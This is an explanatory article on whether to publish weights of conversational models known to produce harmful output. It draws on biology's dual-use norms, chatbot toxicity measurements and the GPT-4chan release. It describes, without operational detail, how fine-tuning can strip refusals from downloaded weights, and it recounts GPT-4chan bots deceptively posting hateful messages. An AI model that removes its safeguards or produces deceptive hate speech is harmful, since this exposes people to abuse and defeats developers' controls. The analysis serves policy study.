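# Publication norms for releasing model weights known to produce harmful output

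## Model weights, open release and dual-use research

A publication norm is a shared expectation in a field about what to make public, to whom and when. In artificial intelligence, one much-disputed norm concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that people need to run it. Some developers publish the weights of conversational models that they know will produce hateful or dangerous text. Biologists faced a similar question earlier, when experiments that helped explain a disease could also help someone make a pathogen more harmful.

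### Conversational models and their weights

A conversational model, or chatbot, is a language model that replies to what a user writes. It turns the user's text into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple calculations to get a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The weights set how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next, and so determine which continuations are likely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is named for its roughly 120 billion weights.

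In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how developers set a model's weights through training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not yet converse well. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning gives the model its conversational manner and trains it to refuse certain requests, such as for help with building a weapon.

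Safeguards include trained refusals and filters, which are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's reply and block it if it looks harmful. A trained refusal is a tendency in the weights themselves, so anyone who obtains the weights also gets that tendency. A filter is part of the product built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines OpenAI's models with a chat interface, content processing and other components, and a person who obtains only a model's weights gets none of those additional components.

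### What a download makes possible

Most people use a conversational model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the user sees only the replies. In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download the weights, with or without the training data and code. Many people call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative's definition of that term also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training-data information that the definition requires.

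Someone who downloads the weights can run the model in private. A hospital could use one on patient records without sending them to another company, and a user without a reliable internet connection could keep working. This privacy also protects users with bad intentions, because the developer does not see their requests. However, Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that while some open-weight models fit on a personal device, others need specialised hardware.

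Downloading the weights also lets researchers study how a model arrives at its answers. This work often requires reading, and sometimes changing, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, which a chat window doesn't allow. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count this access among the main benefits of open weights, along with the chance for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its own model.

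Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also fine-tune it, changing its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost because the expensive part of the training is already complete. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with a stronger model. A developer might use fine-tuning to adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, but a malicious user can use it to train away the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets sometimes erodes safeguards even when no one intends it. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the provider can then inspect the training examples and keeps the altered model on its own machines.

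Model weights are files, so anyone who has them can make perfect copies and share them, whether the weights are original or altered. One person with the skill to remove a model's safeguards can therefore supply the altered model to many people who lack that skill.

### Why a developer cannot recall the weights

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's systems, so the provider has several chances to intervene. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, gives the example of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down a user's account. A provider that finds a flaw can also correct the model for all its customers at once.

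A downloaded model runs without further contact with its developer, so the developer has no account to suspend. Bengio and colleagues note that GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites that host such files, can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users. A determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer may publish a corrected version, but people with the old one must choose to install it. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce against users the developer cannot see.

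Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional". A company can publish private weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. This is a reason to gather evidence before a release, although delay also hurts the researchers and businesses that would have used the model in the meantime. Permanence is also useful to honest users, who can build on a downloaded model without fear that its developer will alter or withdraw it. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that open-weight models may pose a higher risk than closed ones, partly because released weights cannot be withdrawn. He also called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers and cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them.

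### How biologists publish, and what dual use means

Life scientists publish their findings by default. A research group writes a paper that reports its finding and describes its methods in enough detail that another laboratory should be able to repeat the work. The group often also places the underlying data in a public database. It sends the paper to a journal, where an editor asks a few outside specialists to look for errors and unsupported conclusions, a process called peer review. The group revises the paper in response, and the editor accepts or rejects it.

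Sharing knowledge openly is close to a professional creed among scientists. Satyanarayana (2011), in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who believed it is "of the highest value to share your knowledge". Oppenheimer was referring to nuclear research, which Satyanarayana says is still the most closely guarded science in the world. In biology, the decision to share involves more people than the scientists who did the experiment. *The dual use of research ethics committees* describes how universities regulate their members' work, professional societies write codes of conduct, and publishers make the final decision on whether a result appears.

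Research is dual-use when people can use the same results for good or harm. Doctors need to know how a pathogen spreads to prevent disease, for example, but an attacker might want the same knowledge. According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015), the US National Research Council introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" for this situation in 2004. By then the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed had made bioterrorism a public worry. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* traces the discussion back to that period and notes that it focused from the start on the misuse of research results, which is why so much of it concerned what journals should print.

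Work on mousepox, a viral disease of mice, is a plain example of dual-use research. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations altered the virus, and the altered virus overcame mice that had been resistant to the disease. Scientists could learn about immunity and vaccines from this result, but others feared that someone might apply it to a virus that infects people.

Much of biology could conceivably be put to harmful use, so the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use research, defined a narrower category called dual-use research of concern (DURC). *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* gives the board's definition, which covers life-science research that one can reasonably anticipate, on current understanding, will provide knowledge, products or technologies "that could be directly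 misapplied to pose a significant threat". The threat must have broad potential consequences for public health and safety, agriculture, the environment, materiel or national security.

The qualifier "reasonably" excludes far-fetched scenarios, and "directly" seems to exclude findings that an attacker could exploit only after a long research programme of their own. Neither word gives reviewers a numerical threshold. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* concedes that it is hard to foresee how someone might misuse a piece of knowledge without knowing their plans. Imperiale and Casadevall go further and conclude that the concept has failed in its purpose of clearly identifying research that needs extra scrutiny.

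People often confuse gain-of-function research with DURC. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property, and many have nothing to do with disease. *Dual-Use Quickscan* mentions yeast that converts sugar into opiates, which has an obvious criminal use but involves no pathogen. The public dispute is about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and the mousepox work is an early example. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls such work "dangerous gain-of-function" research and prohibits federal funding for it. Guidance from the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* office lists outcomes that fall under the policy, including an agent that spreads more easily or infects a different range of hosts.

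Research that enhances pathogens raises two separate worries: the pathogen might escape from the laboratory by accident, and someone might misuse the published findings. Publication norms mainly address the second, because rejecting a paper does not make the laboratory more secure. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* (Suk, Bartels and colleagues, 2014) observes that the arguments over influenza experiments raised the question of whether scientists should do such research at all, as well as whether and how they should make the findings public. A developer of AI models faces the same two decisions, first when it trains a model and again when it considers releasing it.

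### Norms, laws and company policies

One publication norm is that biologists describe their methods in full. The law usually does not require this, but scientists comply because editors and colleagues expect it, and a group that withholds its methods will have trouble getting its paper accepted or its results believed. Publication norms can also require restraint. Researchers who find a security flaw in software commonly tell its maker before they tell the public, and their peers think poorly of those who do not.

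A law differs from a norm in that a state makes it and can punish those who break it, whether or not they agree with its purpose. The US government's policy on high-risk life-science research works mainly through funding, and it takes effect long before there is a paper to publish. A company's policy binds only its own staff and perhaps its customers, and management can change it. OpenAI released the weights of its GPT-2 model in 2019 and did not release those of another language model until August 2025. This change in practice did not oblige other developers to follow.

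A practice that begins in one company can become an expectation across the field, and legislators sometimes turn such expectations into law. The framework by Tse and colleagues is meant to start that process for open weights, though developers are free to ignore it. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, a company that publishes the weights of powerful models. The framework has little to build on so far. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI in several jurisdictions, found that safety practices differed widely between developers and that no standards were commonly adopted. Unlike biologists, who nearly all accept a default and argue about exceptions to it, AI developers have not yet agreed on one.

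### Open and closed models in late 2026

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models are closed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about three months behind by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Most of the other capable open-weight models are also Chinese, as Hedlin notes. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai as cheaper competitors to the closed American services. The disagreement over such releases is now public. In July, Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that dozens of technology companies had signed a letter in favour of open weights and that Anthropic had not.

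Much of the debate over open release concerns what the most capable models might enable. A developer may also know that a particular model, whatever its size, readily produces hateful or dangerous text. Should the developer publish that model's weights, and how far can biologists' experience with hazardous findings guide the decision?

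## What it means to know that a model produces harmful output

A developer may know that a model produces harmful output because it has measured how often the model does so, because it trained the model to do so, or because it expects users to remove the safeguards. These kinds of knowledge tend to apply to different kinds of models, and none of them proves that a release will hurt anyone.

### Three kinds of model

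Some models learn harmful speech by accident. Developers trained early chatbots on millions of exchanges from Reddit and other websites, and the chatbots learned insults along with small talk. The developer of such a model usually knows how often it produced harmful output in testing, for example that 5% of its replies to a set of test prompts were offensive. The developer cannot tell from this rate who will read such replies after the release or what effect they will have.

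Other models are harmful by design. The maker of GPT-4chan, for instance, trained it on posts from a forum notorious for hate speech, and safety researchers sometimes make harmful models to study them. The developer of such a model hardly needs a test to learn that it can produce harmful text, although a test would show how often it does.

A third group of models refuse harmful requests, but their developers know that users can fine-tune the refusals away. A developer may measure a very low rate of harmful replies and still foresee harmful use. The measured rate offers little reassurance because it applies only to the unaltered model.

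Proof of harm would require more than knowing that a model produces harmful output. It would require, for example, evidence that the model's advice injured a user or that a criminal relied on its instructions. This evidence normally arrives after a release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights, so a norm that required it would come too late for the model in question. But if the possibility of harmful output were enough, the norm would cover nearly every conversational model.

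### The tests that biologists use

The US definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) also has to apply before there is any proof, so it is based on the risk of misuse that one can reasonably anticipate. *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), a guide for universities from the US National Institutes of Health, says that assessing this risk "requires speculation". The guide limits the speculation by having reviewers first check whether the work involves any of 15 listed agents and toxins, and then whether it could produce any of seven listed experimental effects. They judge whether the work is DURC only after these checks. AI developers have no agreed lists of this kind.

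All three kinds of model could pass the "reasonably anticipated" test. The developer of an accidentally harmful model has already seen the output, and the developer of a deliberately harmful one intended it. With a safeguarded model, the developer has to predict what other people will do, but the prediction is reasonable if people have removed similar safeguards before.

The second test is harder to apply. The 2014 definition, reproduced in NIH's *Public Health Security*, covers results that someone could "directly" misapply. A deliberately harmful model meets this description as soon as someone downloads it. A safeguarded model arguably does not, because the user has to change it first. In its May 2024 guidance, the United States Government (2024) replaced "directly misapplied" with "misapplied to do harm with no, or only minor, modification". Under this wording, the dispute is whether fine-tuning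 away a model's refusals counts as a minor modification. The government has since issued new rules on dangerous gain-of-function research, so the 2024 wording serves here as a way of thinking about models, not a statement of current policy.

Dual use research of concern (DURC) must also pose a large-scale threat, such as one to public health or national security. A chatbot that insults one user in ten would not meet that standard. A model that rarely gives harmful replies might, if those replies gave real help to someone building a weapon. A developer therefore needs to know what the harmful replies contain as well as how frequent they are.

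### Three harms from a chatbot

For accidentally harmful models, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) tried to make "harmful" more precise in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* by distinguishing three harms. "E2E" stands for end-to-end, meaning that the chatbot learns from example conversations to reply directly, without first classifying what the user wants.

In the "instigator effect", also called the Tay effect, the chatbot itself produces offensive content. The second name comes from Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in March 2016 because of its offensive language. What counts as offensive depends partly on the audience. For example, one chatbot read out a news story about the death of Santa Claus, which is unsuitable only if a child is listening.

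In the "yea-sayer effect", a chatbot agrees with a user's harmful statement or otherwise responds to it inappropriately. It is also called the ELIZA effect, after an early program that reflected users' own words back to them. The reply "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself but offensive after a racist remark, so a developer cannot catch this harm by looking at replies in isolation.

The "impostor effect" is unsafe advice in a situation where bad advice is dangerous, such as a medical emergency, a fire or a conversation with someone who intends to harm themselves. Dinan and colleagues cite a study by Bickmore and colleagues in which a participant told Apple's Siri that they were taking a strong opioid painkiller and asked how much alcohol they could drink that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant took this to mean that drinking was safe until then. Bickmore's team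 judged that the misunderstanding could have been fatal. No one was harmed, so even this case shows foreseeable rather than proven harm.

### How often chatbots gave offensive replies

To measure the instigator effect, Dinan and colleagues tested five systems. Two were versions of Facebook's BlenderBot, with 90 million and 2.7 billion weights. The others were Microsoft's DialoGPT, OpenAI's general language model GPT-2, and Kuki, a chatbot that runs largely on hand-written rules. GPT-2 was not built for conversation, so the researchers trimmed its output to resemble a reply.

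Each system received 180 prompts in each of four settings. The "safe" prompts came from pleasant conversations between paid workers whose instructions forbade offensive language. The "real-world noise" prompts were Twitter posts, which are closer to what a public chatbot might receive. The "unsafe" prompts were messages that people had labelled as abusive or otherwise unacceptable. The "adversarial unsafe" prompts came from conversations in which people had tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive.

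Three automatic tools then checked the replies. One looked for words and phrases on a list of offensive terms. Another was a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. The third was Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity between 0 and 1. Any score above 0.5 counted as toxic. The table gives the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged.

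| System | Safe | Real-world noise | Unsafe | Adversarial unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BlenderBot, 90 million weights | 1.11 | 16.67 | 18.89 | 19.44 |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion weights | 2.78 | 15.00 | 28.33 | 23.33 |
| DialoGPT | 8.89 | 13.33 | 44.44 | 19.44 |
| GPT-2 | 12.78 | 11.11 | 40.56 | 36.11 |
| Kuki | 6.11 | 9.44 | 26.67 | 9.44 |

All five systems did worse on abusive messages than on pleasant ones, and the difference was sometimes large. The tools flagged 16 of DialoGPT's 180 replies in the safe setting and 80 in the unsafe one. A developer who tested DialoGPT only on polite conversation would have badly underestimated how often it replied harmfully to rude users. But DialoGPT's rate fell again when the prompts came from people trying to provoke a chatbot. Dinan and colleagues suggest that such prompts often contain subtler abuse, which the chatbot may not recognize or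 the tools may miss in its replies.

The result also depends heavily on the tool. The word list flagged 0.56% of DialoGPT's replies to the unsafe prompts, Perspective flagged 17.78% and the classifier flagged 42.22%. None of these replies was flagged by all three tools.

Dinan and colleagues tested the tools on 500 messages that people had labelled. The classifier found 49% of the unsafe messages, Perspective 35% and the word list 7%. When the word list flagged a message, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 70% for the classifier. The classifier's mistakes included flagging BlenderBot for expressing a preference for whiskey over wine. A published rate of unsafe output therefore depends on both the model and the tool, and a developer could report a flatteringly low rate by choosing the word list.

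### Agreement and dangerous advice are harder to measure

To test for the yea-sayer effect, Dinan and colleagues wrote 510 insulting statements about social groups by pairing groups with negative adjectives and putting each pair into three nearly identical sentences, such as "Women are foolish" and "I think women are foolish". They looked for signs of agreement in the replies. One tool checked whether the reply sounded positive, another whether it lacked a negative word such as "not", and a classifier judged whether it was offensive in context.

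The tools gave conflicting results. By tone, 76% of DialoGPT's replies seemed to agree with the insult, and the classifier marked 72% as offensive, but only 4% lacked a negative word such as "don't". This was because over half of the replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase typical of Reddit, and went on to agree. Small changes in wording also affected the results. The larger BlenderBot's replies mildly disagreed with "I think women are foolish" but strongly agreed when the sentence began "Women are usually".

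Three members of the team also read 75 exchanges themselves. They mostly agreed on which replies affirmed the insult, but all three concluded that this was the wrong thing to measure. A reply that only expresses confusion does not affirm an insult, but it may still be a poor answer to hate speech.

They offered no test for the impostor effect, the harm most likely to cause a death, because they knew of no open tool that could detect requests for emergency help in conversations with chatbots. They recommended that researchers build one so that a chatbot could respond with a message written by experts, such as one giving the number for the emergency services. In 2021, the best measurements researchers had were for offensive language.

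### What the tests cannot show

Dinan and colleagues present their tests as a first check. The tests can reveal particular faults but cannot show that a model has none, and a developer could tune a model to pass them. The prompts are in English and come largely from workers in the United States, so the results may not carry over to other languages or cultures. The tools also have biases. Earlier research found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets could label tweets by African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other people's.

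The number of prompts also limits what a test can show. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one prompt in 1,000. The chance that a test of 180 prompts draws no such reply is 0.999^180, or about 84%. A test of this size can find common rudeness, but it will usually miss a rare and serious failure. If a million users each sent the model one prompt a day, it would produce that failure about 1,000 times a day.

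Any actual harm would come from what readers do with the text, and even a perfect measurement of the original weights would not cover that.

### A framework for deciding on release

A developer needs more than a measured rate of harmful output to decide whether to publish. Dinan and colleagues therefore proposed an eight-part framework and applied it to a hypothetical case in which researchers have trained a dialogue model with several billion weights, mainly on English conversations from the internet. The researchers have published a paper about the model and want to release the weights so that other academics can reproduce and extend the work.

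The researchers begin with the *intended use*, which is further research. They should also consider unintended uses, such as a company building a product on the model, and ask whether their purpose requires this form of release. They then consider the *audience*. Most users will probably speak English and know something about machine learning, but the researchers cannot easily predict how many people will use the model.

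The next two parts are to *envision impact* and to *investigate* it. To envision impact, the researchers look at what happened after similar releases, and might imagine how a science-fiction writer would turn their work into a dystopia. They then investigate by using automatic tools or human judges to estimate how often and in what circumstances the model behaves badly. The framework also includes *wider viewpoints*, which the researchers could get from outside colleagues or a workshop, because a team can overlook problems in its own work.

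Under *policies*, the researchers choose the terms of release. They might use a restrictive licence, publish smaller versions first or give the weights only to people who ask. Releasing on request still lets others reproduce the work, but someone has to review every application. For *transparency*, the researchers publish a model card, which describes the model's intended uses and limitations and can include their test results. For *feedback*, they set up a channel such as a public page where users report problems, and may release an improved version in response.

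This last part works less well for open weights than for a website, because people who have the old version can keep using it. The framework also sets no threshold, so two teams whose models give offensive replies at the same 20% rate could follow all eight steps and reach opposite decisions about publishing. Dinan and colleagues meant it as guidance and did not want it to block useful research except in extreme cases. It would mainly make developers find out what they are releasing and tell others.

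### What developers did between 2019 and 2022

The best-documented decisions about accidentally harmful chatbots involved models far less capable than today's. Those decisions are still useful because three large companies faced much the same problem and chose differently.

Microsoft released DialoGPT in November 2019. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe training the model on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, after removing replies that contained terms on a blocklist and leaving out many forums likely to be offensive. The model could still produce offensive text or agree with unethical statements. The researchers published the weights, partly so that others could study these faults, but withheld the decoder "owing to occasional toxic outputs". The decoder is the code that generates replies by picking each word from the model's probabilities.

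Withholding the decoder may have made users stop and think, but it could not keep the model from anyone with basic programming skills. Microsoft's own project page, *DialoGPT* (2019), links to decoders by other people, including one that is ten lines long. The word "occasional" also seems too mild, given the rates of 9% to 44% that Dinan and colleagues later measured.

In January 2020, Adiwardana and Luong announced in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google would not yet offer a public demonstration of Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, because it was difficult to make the model safe and unbiased. They said Google had not decided whether to release the weights but might do so within months to help other researchers. By 2021 Google had not released them, and Dinan and colleagues noted that this made Meena's results hard to reproduce.

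Facebook published both the code and the weights of BlenderBot in April 2020, in sizes up to 9.4 billion weights. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) argued that releasing a model was the most reliable way to give others full insight into what it could do. They also reported that a classifier flagged as unsafe 9.5% of the replies that the smallest model, with 90 million weights, gave to Reddit conversations, and 1.6% of its replies to more polite ones. The classifier flagged more of the replies that people had written in the same conversations, 18.5% and 3.8% respectively. Dinan and colleagues later found that the version with 2.7 billion weights did worse than the smallest model on abusive messages.

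In August 2022, researchers at Meta, formerly Facebook, released a successor under the framework that Dinan and colleagues had proposed. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports results for the same four settings, which Meta also included in a model card. Before Meta added filters, the tools flagged between 5.0% and 29.4% of replies from the version with 3 billion weights, depending on the setting. On Meta's public website, users marked only 0.04% of that version's messages as rude or inappropriate, but the website had filters and the figure counts only messages that users chose to mark. The higher figures are the relevant ones for deciding whether to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

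Meta let anyone download the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion weights, but offered the largest, with 175 billion, only to approved researchers and organisations. It restricted the largest model because it expected larger models to be easier to misuse, not because of the rates of unsafe replies it had measured. In three of the four settings, the largest model gave fewer unsafe replies than the one with 3 billion weights. It did worse only when the prompts came from people trying to provoke a chatbot.

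## GPT-4chan: releasing a chatbot trained on hate speech

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, published the weights of GPT-4chan, a model he had trained to imitate one of the most hateful forums on the internet. Microsoft, Google and Facebook, by contrast, tried to make their chatbots less offensive and then had to decide what to do about the offensive replies that remained.

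### The experiment and the release

Kilcher began with GPT-J, an open-weight language model with about 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. He fine-tuned it on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynistic views. The posts were already public. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) had released 134.5 million of them, written between June 2016 and November 2019, to help researchers study 4chan and its role on the wider web.

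Kilcher then used the model to run bots on /pol/ without telling its users. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that some users thought the prolific new poster was a government agent or a whole team of people. Empty messages eventually exposed the bots. Real users often post a picture without text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not supply the picture. The bots wrote about 15,000 messages in one day, more than a tenth of the board's posts by Kilcher's estimate, and over 30,000 in total.

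On 3 June Kilcher described the experiment in a YouTube video. He uploaded the weights to Hugging Face and published code for running the model and a website where anyone could try it. He did not publish the code for the bots, which he describes in The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022) as the hard part of the engineering. Someone with coding knowledge could still have rebuilt the bots around the model.

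The model card warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech and other offensive text, and strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits. It also suggested legitimate uses. Boing Boing's *AI text generator trained on 4chan* (2022) mentions two of them, detecting toxic text and studying how people talk in anonymous communities. The card was clear about what the model did, but users were free to ignore its advice.

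### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's terms of service allowed it to remove anything that concerned it, but *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) found that the company had not yet written rules about which models to accept. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release. Lewis Tunstall, an employee, later said that a feature for restricting access had not been ready and that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

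Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, opened a public discussion titled *Decision to Post* on the model's page by asking why Kilcher had deployed the bots. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, replied that her main concern was free access to the model. She wanted Hugging Face to copy the way medical researchers share sensitive data, which requires applicants to describe their project and sign an agreement before they receive the data.

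Three days after the release, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He said that after much internal debate the company would keep the model, provided that the model card and video clearly warned about its problems and that visitors could no longer try it on the page. He thought researchers could use the model to study the effects of such training data, which larger models sometimes learn from as well.

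Other users pointed out that the second condition did little, because someone who wanted thousands of hateful messages would download the weights instead of typing into a text box. On 7 June Hugging Face hurriedly finished its gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan. The feature requires users to log in, accept the terms and share contact details with the model's owner before downloading. Soon afterwards the company blocked all downloads.

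By then users had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy* (2022) in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The block came too late to contain the weights, because copies were available elsewhere. When one user complained that the new gate had locked them out of a research project, another replied with links to a full copy. oobabooga's *GPT-4chan*, a page in the manual for a program that runs chatbots on personal computers, later directed readers to such copies.

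### Which act the researchers condemned

Kilcher deployed bots on people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and he also published the model's weights. Critics often conflated the two. The objection about consent applies only to the bots, and it would be just as strong if he had kept the model private. If he had only published the model, his critics would have had to argue from what other people might do with it.

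In *Automated Trolling*, Vee (2022) considers both running the bots on /pol/ and releasing the model's weights clear violations of universities' research ethics guidelines. This is easier to accept for the bots, because the users of /pol/ were unwitting subjects, while publishing a file has no subjects in that sense. Oakden-Rayner connected the two acts better by arguing that the experiment had demonstrated the risk of the release, since anyone with the weights could try the same thing. Kilcher answered that the experiment had nothing to do with Hugging Face, which only stored the model.

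On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement, and by 5 July 360 people had signed it. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who had compiled the 4chan dataset, and Emily Dinan, whose framework for release decisions had appeared the year before. Liang and Reich (2022) condemn Kilcher's "deployment" of the model. They object that he used it to post over 30,000 messages deceptively, and conclude that his decision "to deploy this bot" was unreasonable by any test. They do not mention Hugging Face or the downloadable weights.

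The signatories also accept that researchers might have good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to recognise and analyse online abuse. But AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reported that the signatories were condemning the creation of the model, which contradicts the statement, and Vee wrote that they were censuring its release. Vee's reading is possible, because some people use "deployment" for any way of making a model available, but the details in the statement are all about the bots. A developer who wanted to publish a similar model without running bots could not tell from the statement whether the signatories would object.

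### Kilcher's defence

Kilcher most often answered that nobody had shown any actual harm. In Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), he says that the bots did not hurt anyone on 4chan, where users expect vile language. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, replies in the same article that the harm was obviously foreseeable and that people shouldn't have to wait for it to happen. Kurenkov compares Kilcher's answer to releasing a toolkit for malicious software and pointing out a few days later that it has not hurt anyone yet.

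The critics are right that a few days without a reported injury proves very little. Kilcher's point about 4chan also applies only to the bots, since anyone who downloads the model can post its output on a forum for teenagers or cancer patients. But nobody in the Hugging Face discussion could name a case of harm from the downloaded weights, and Kurenkov himself concluded only that Kilcher's actions were harmful and unethical "to some extent".

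Kilcher also argued that GPT-4chan added almost nothing to what people could already do. He asked for a likely harm that someone could not cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. He had withheld the bot code, and most websites require users to log in, which makes automatic posting difficult. Even 4chan had blocked him. He conceded that publishing more information always has some effect, but doubted that the effect was significant here.

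Kurenkov replied that Kilcher had done several steps of the work for anyone who wanted a hate-speech bot by explaining the idea, training the model and publishing code for running it on a server. This would help someone who could program but knew little about AI. An expert would have gained less, because GPT-J and the 4chan posts were already public. Cramer gave the model four harmless tweets and got offensive or otherwise wild replies to three of them. But she did not report trying the same tweets on GPT-J, so her test does not show how much the fine-tuning added. Neither side measured this, although it was what they disagreed about.

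A third argument was that the model was useful for research. Kilcher told Vice that he had posted it so others could reproduce his results. Kurenkov agreed that researchers could use it to generate examples for training hate-speech detectors, and that a ready-made model would save them time. However, he listed four earlier projects that had generated hate speech for this purpose without releasing a model trained to produce it. Kilcher had asked researchers to contact him for the records of the bots' conversations, and Kurenkov thought he could have shared the weights on request too.

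Kurenkov was also certain that most of the 1,400 downloads were not by academics, although he gave no evidence about who the users were.

Some research on /pol/ posts does not require a hateful model. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite the posts, removing the toxicity and keeping the facts. Another model fine-tuned on the rewritten posts correctly answered 92% of questions about those facts. This method would not help someone study how a model comes to produce hate speech, so it addresses only part of Kilcher's argument.

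### The truthfulness result

Kilcher claimed that training on 4chan had made the model more truthful. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Delangue had mentioned this result when he explained why Hugging Face was keeping the model.

Kurenkov showed why the result means little. On the multiple-choice version of the test, all three models did worse than random guessing because they had learned popular myths from their training data. Suppose that guessing would score 25% and that a model that tends to choose the myths scores 20%. If further training makes its choices more random, its score will rise towards 25% even though it has learned nothing true. Kurenkov suggested that fine-tuning on random strings of characters would have improved the score even more.

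GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers. But this version of the test counts an answer as truthful if it makes no false statement, so an irrelevant reply can pass. The grader, a version of GPT-3, had probably not learned to judge answers written in the style of 4chan.

A newer model, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, casts further doubt on the claim. Yotsuba is a version of Qwen 2.5 trained on a cleaned copy of the same dataset, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.33 to 48.54 after that training. This was not an exact repeat of Kilcher's test because the base model was different, but it suggests that 4chan posts do not generally make models more truthful.

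Kilcher later said he had meant to expose a flaw in the benchmark. Vee accepts this as a legitimate contribution to AI research, and Kurenkov's analysis tends to support it, since a good test of truthfulness should not reward confusion. Critics cited by Vee replied that Kilcher could have made the point without releasing the model. He could have published only the scores, but other researchers would then have had more trouble checking them.

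### Objections to the statement

Some people who disapproved of the release also disliked the researchers' response. In Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, Dustin Tran, a senior researcher at Google Brain, says that he opposed the model's unrestricted deployment but that a letter condemning one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". He thinks there must be more civil and practical approaches.

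Vee pointed out that Liang and Reich wrote on behalf of "the AI community", but most of the signatories worked at universities and technology companies, while thousands or perhaps millions of people elsewhere can now train models with free tools. Kilcher, who described himself as a YouTuber playing a prank, was working outside any institution and had no ethics board to ask for permission. In their defence, the signatories had few other ways to show disapproval, and they acknowledged in the statement that the field lacked norms for such cases.

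The statement did nothing to control the weights, though. It appeared two weeks after Hugging Face had blocked the downloads, and it did not propose a procedure for future cases. Oakden-Rayner's complaint to Hugging Face had a much quicker effect.

Kilcher told The Verge that if he had to criticise anything, it would be the decision to start the project, because he could have spent the time on something with a more positive outcome.

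### Hugging Face's policy and later 4chan models

Hugging Face published a content policy in August 2022. Gorwa and Veale found that the policy gave fairly clear rules for comments but only invited public discussion about models. The company rewrote it in June 2023 to cover both models and comments. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, including consent to what people see. That value would count against Kilcher's bots, whose readers had not agreed to see machine-written abuse.

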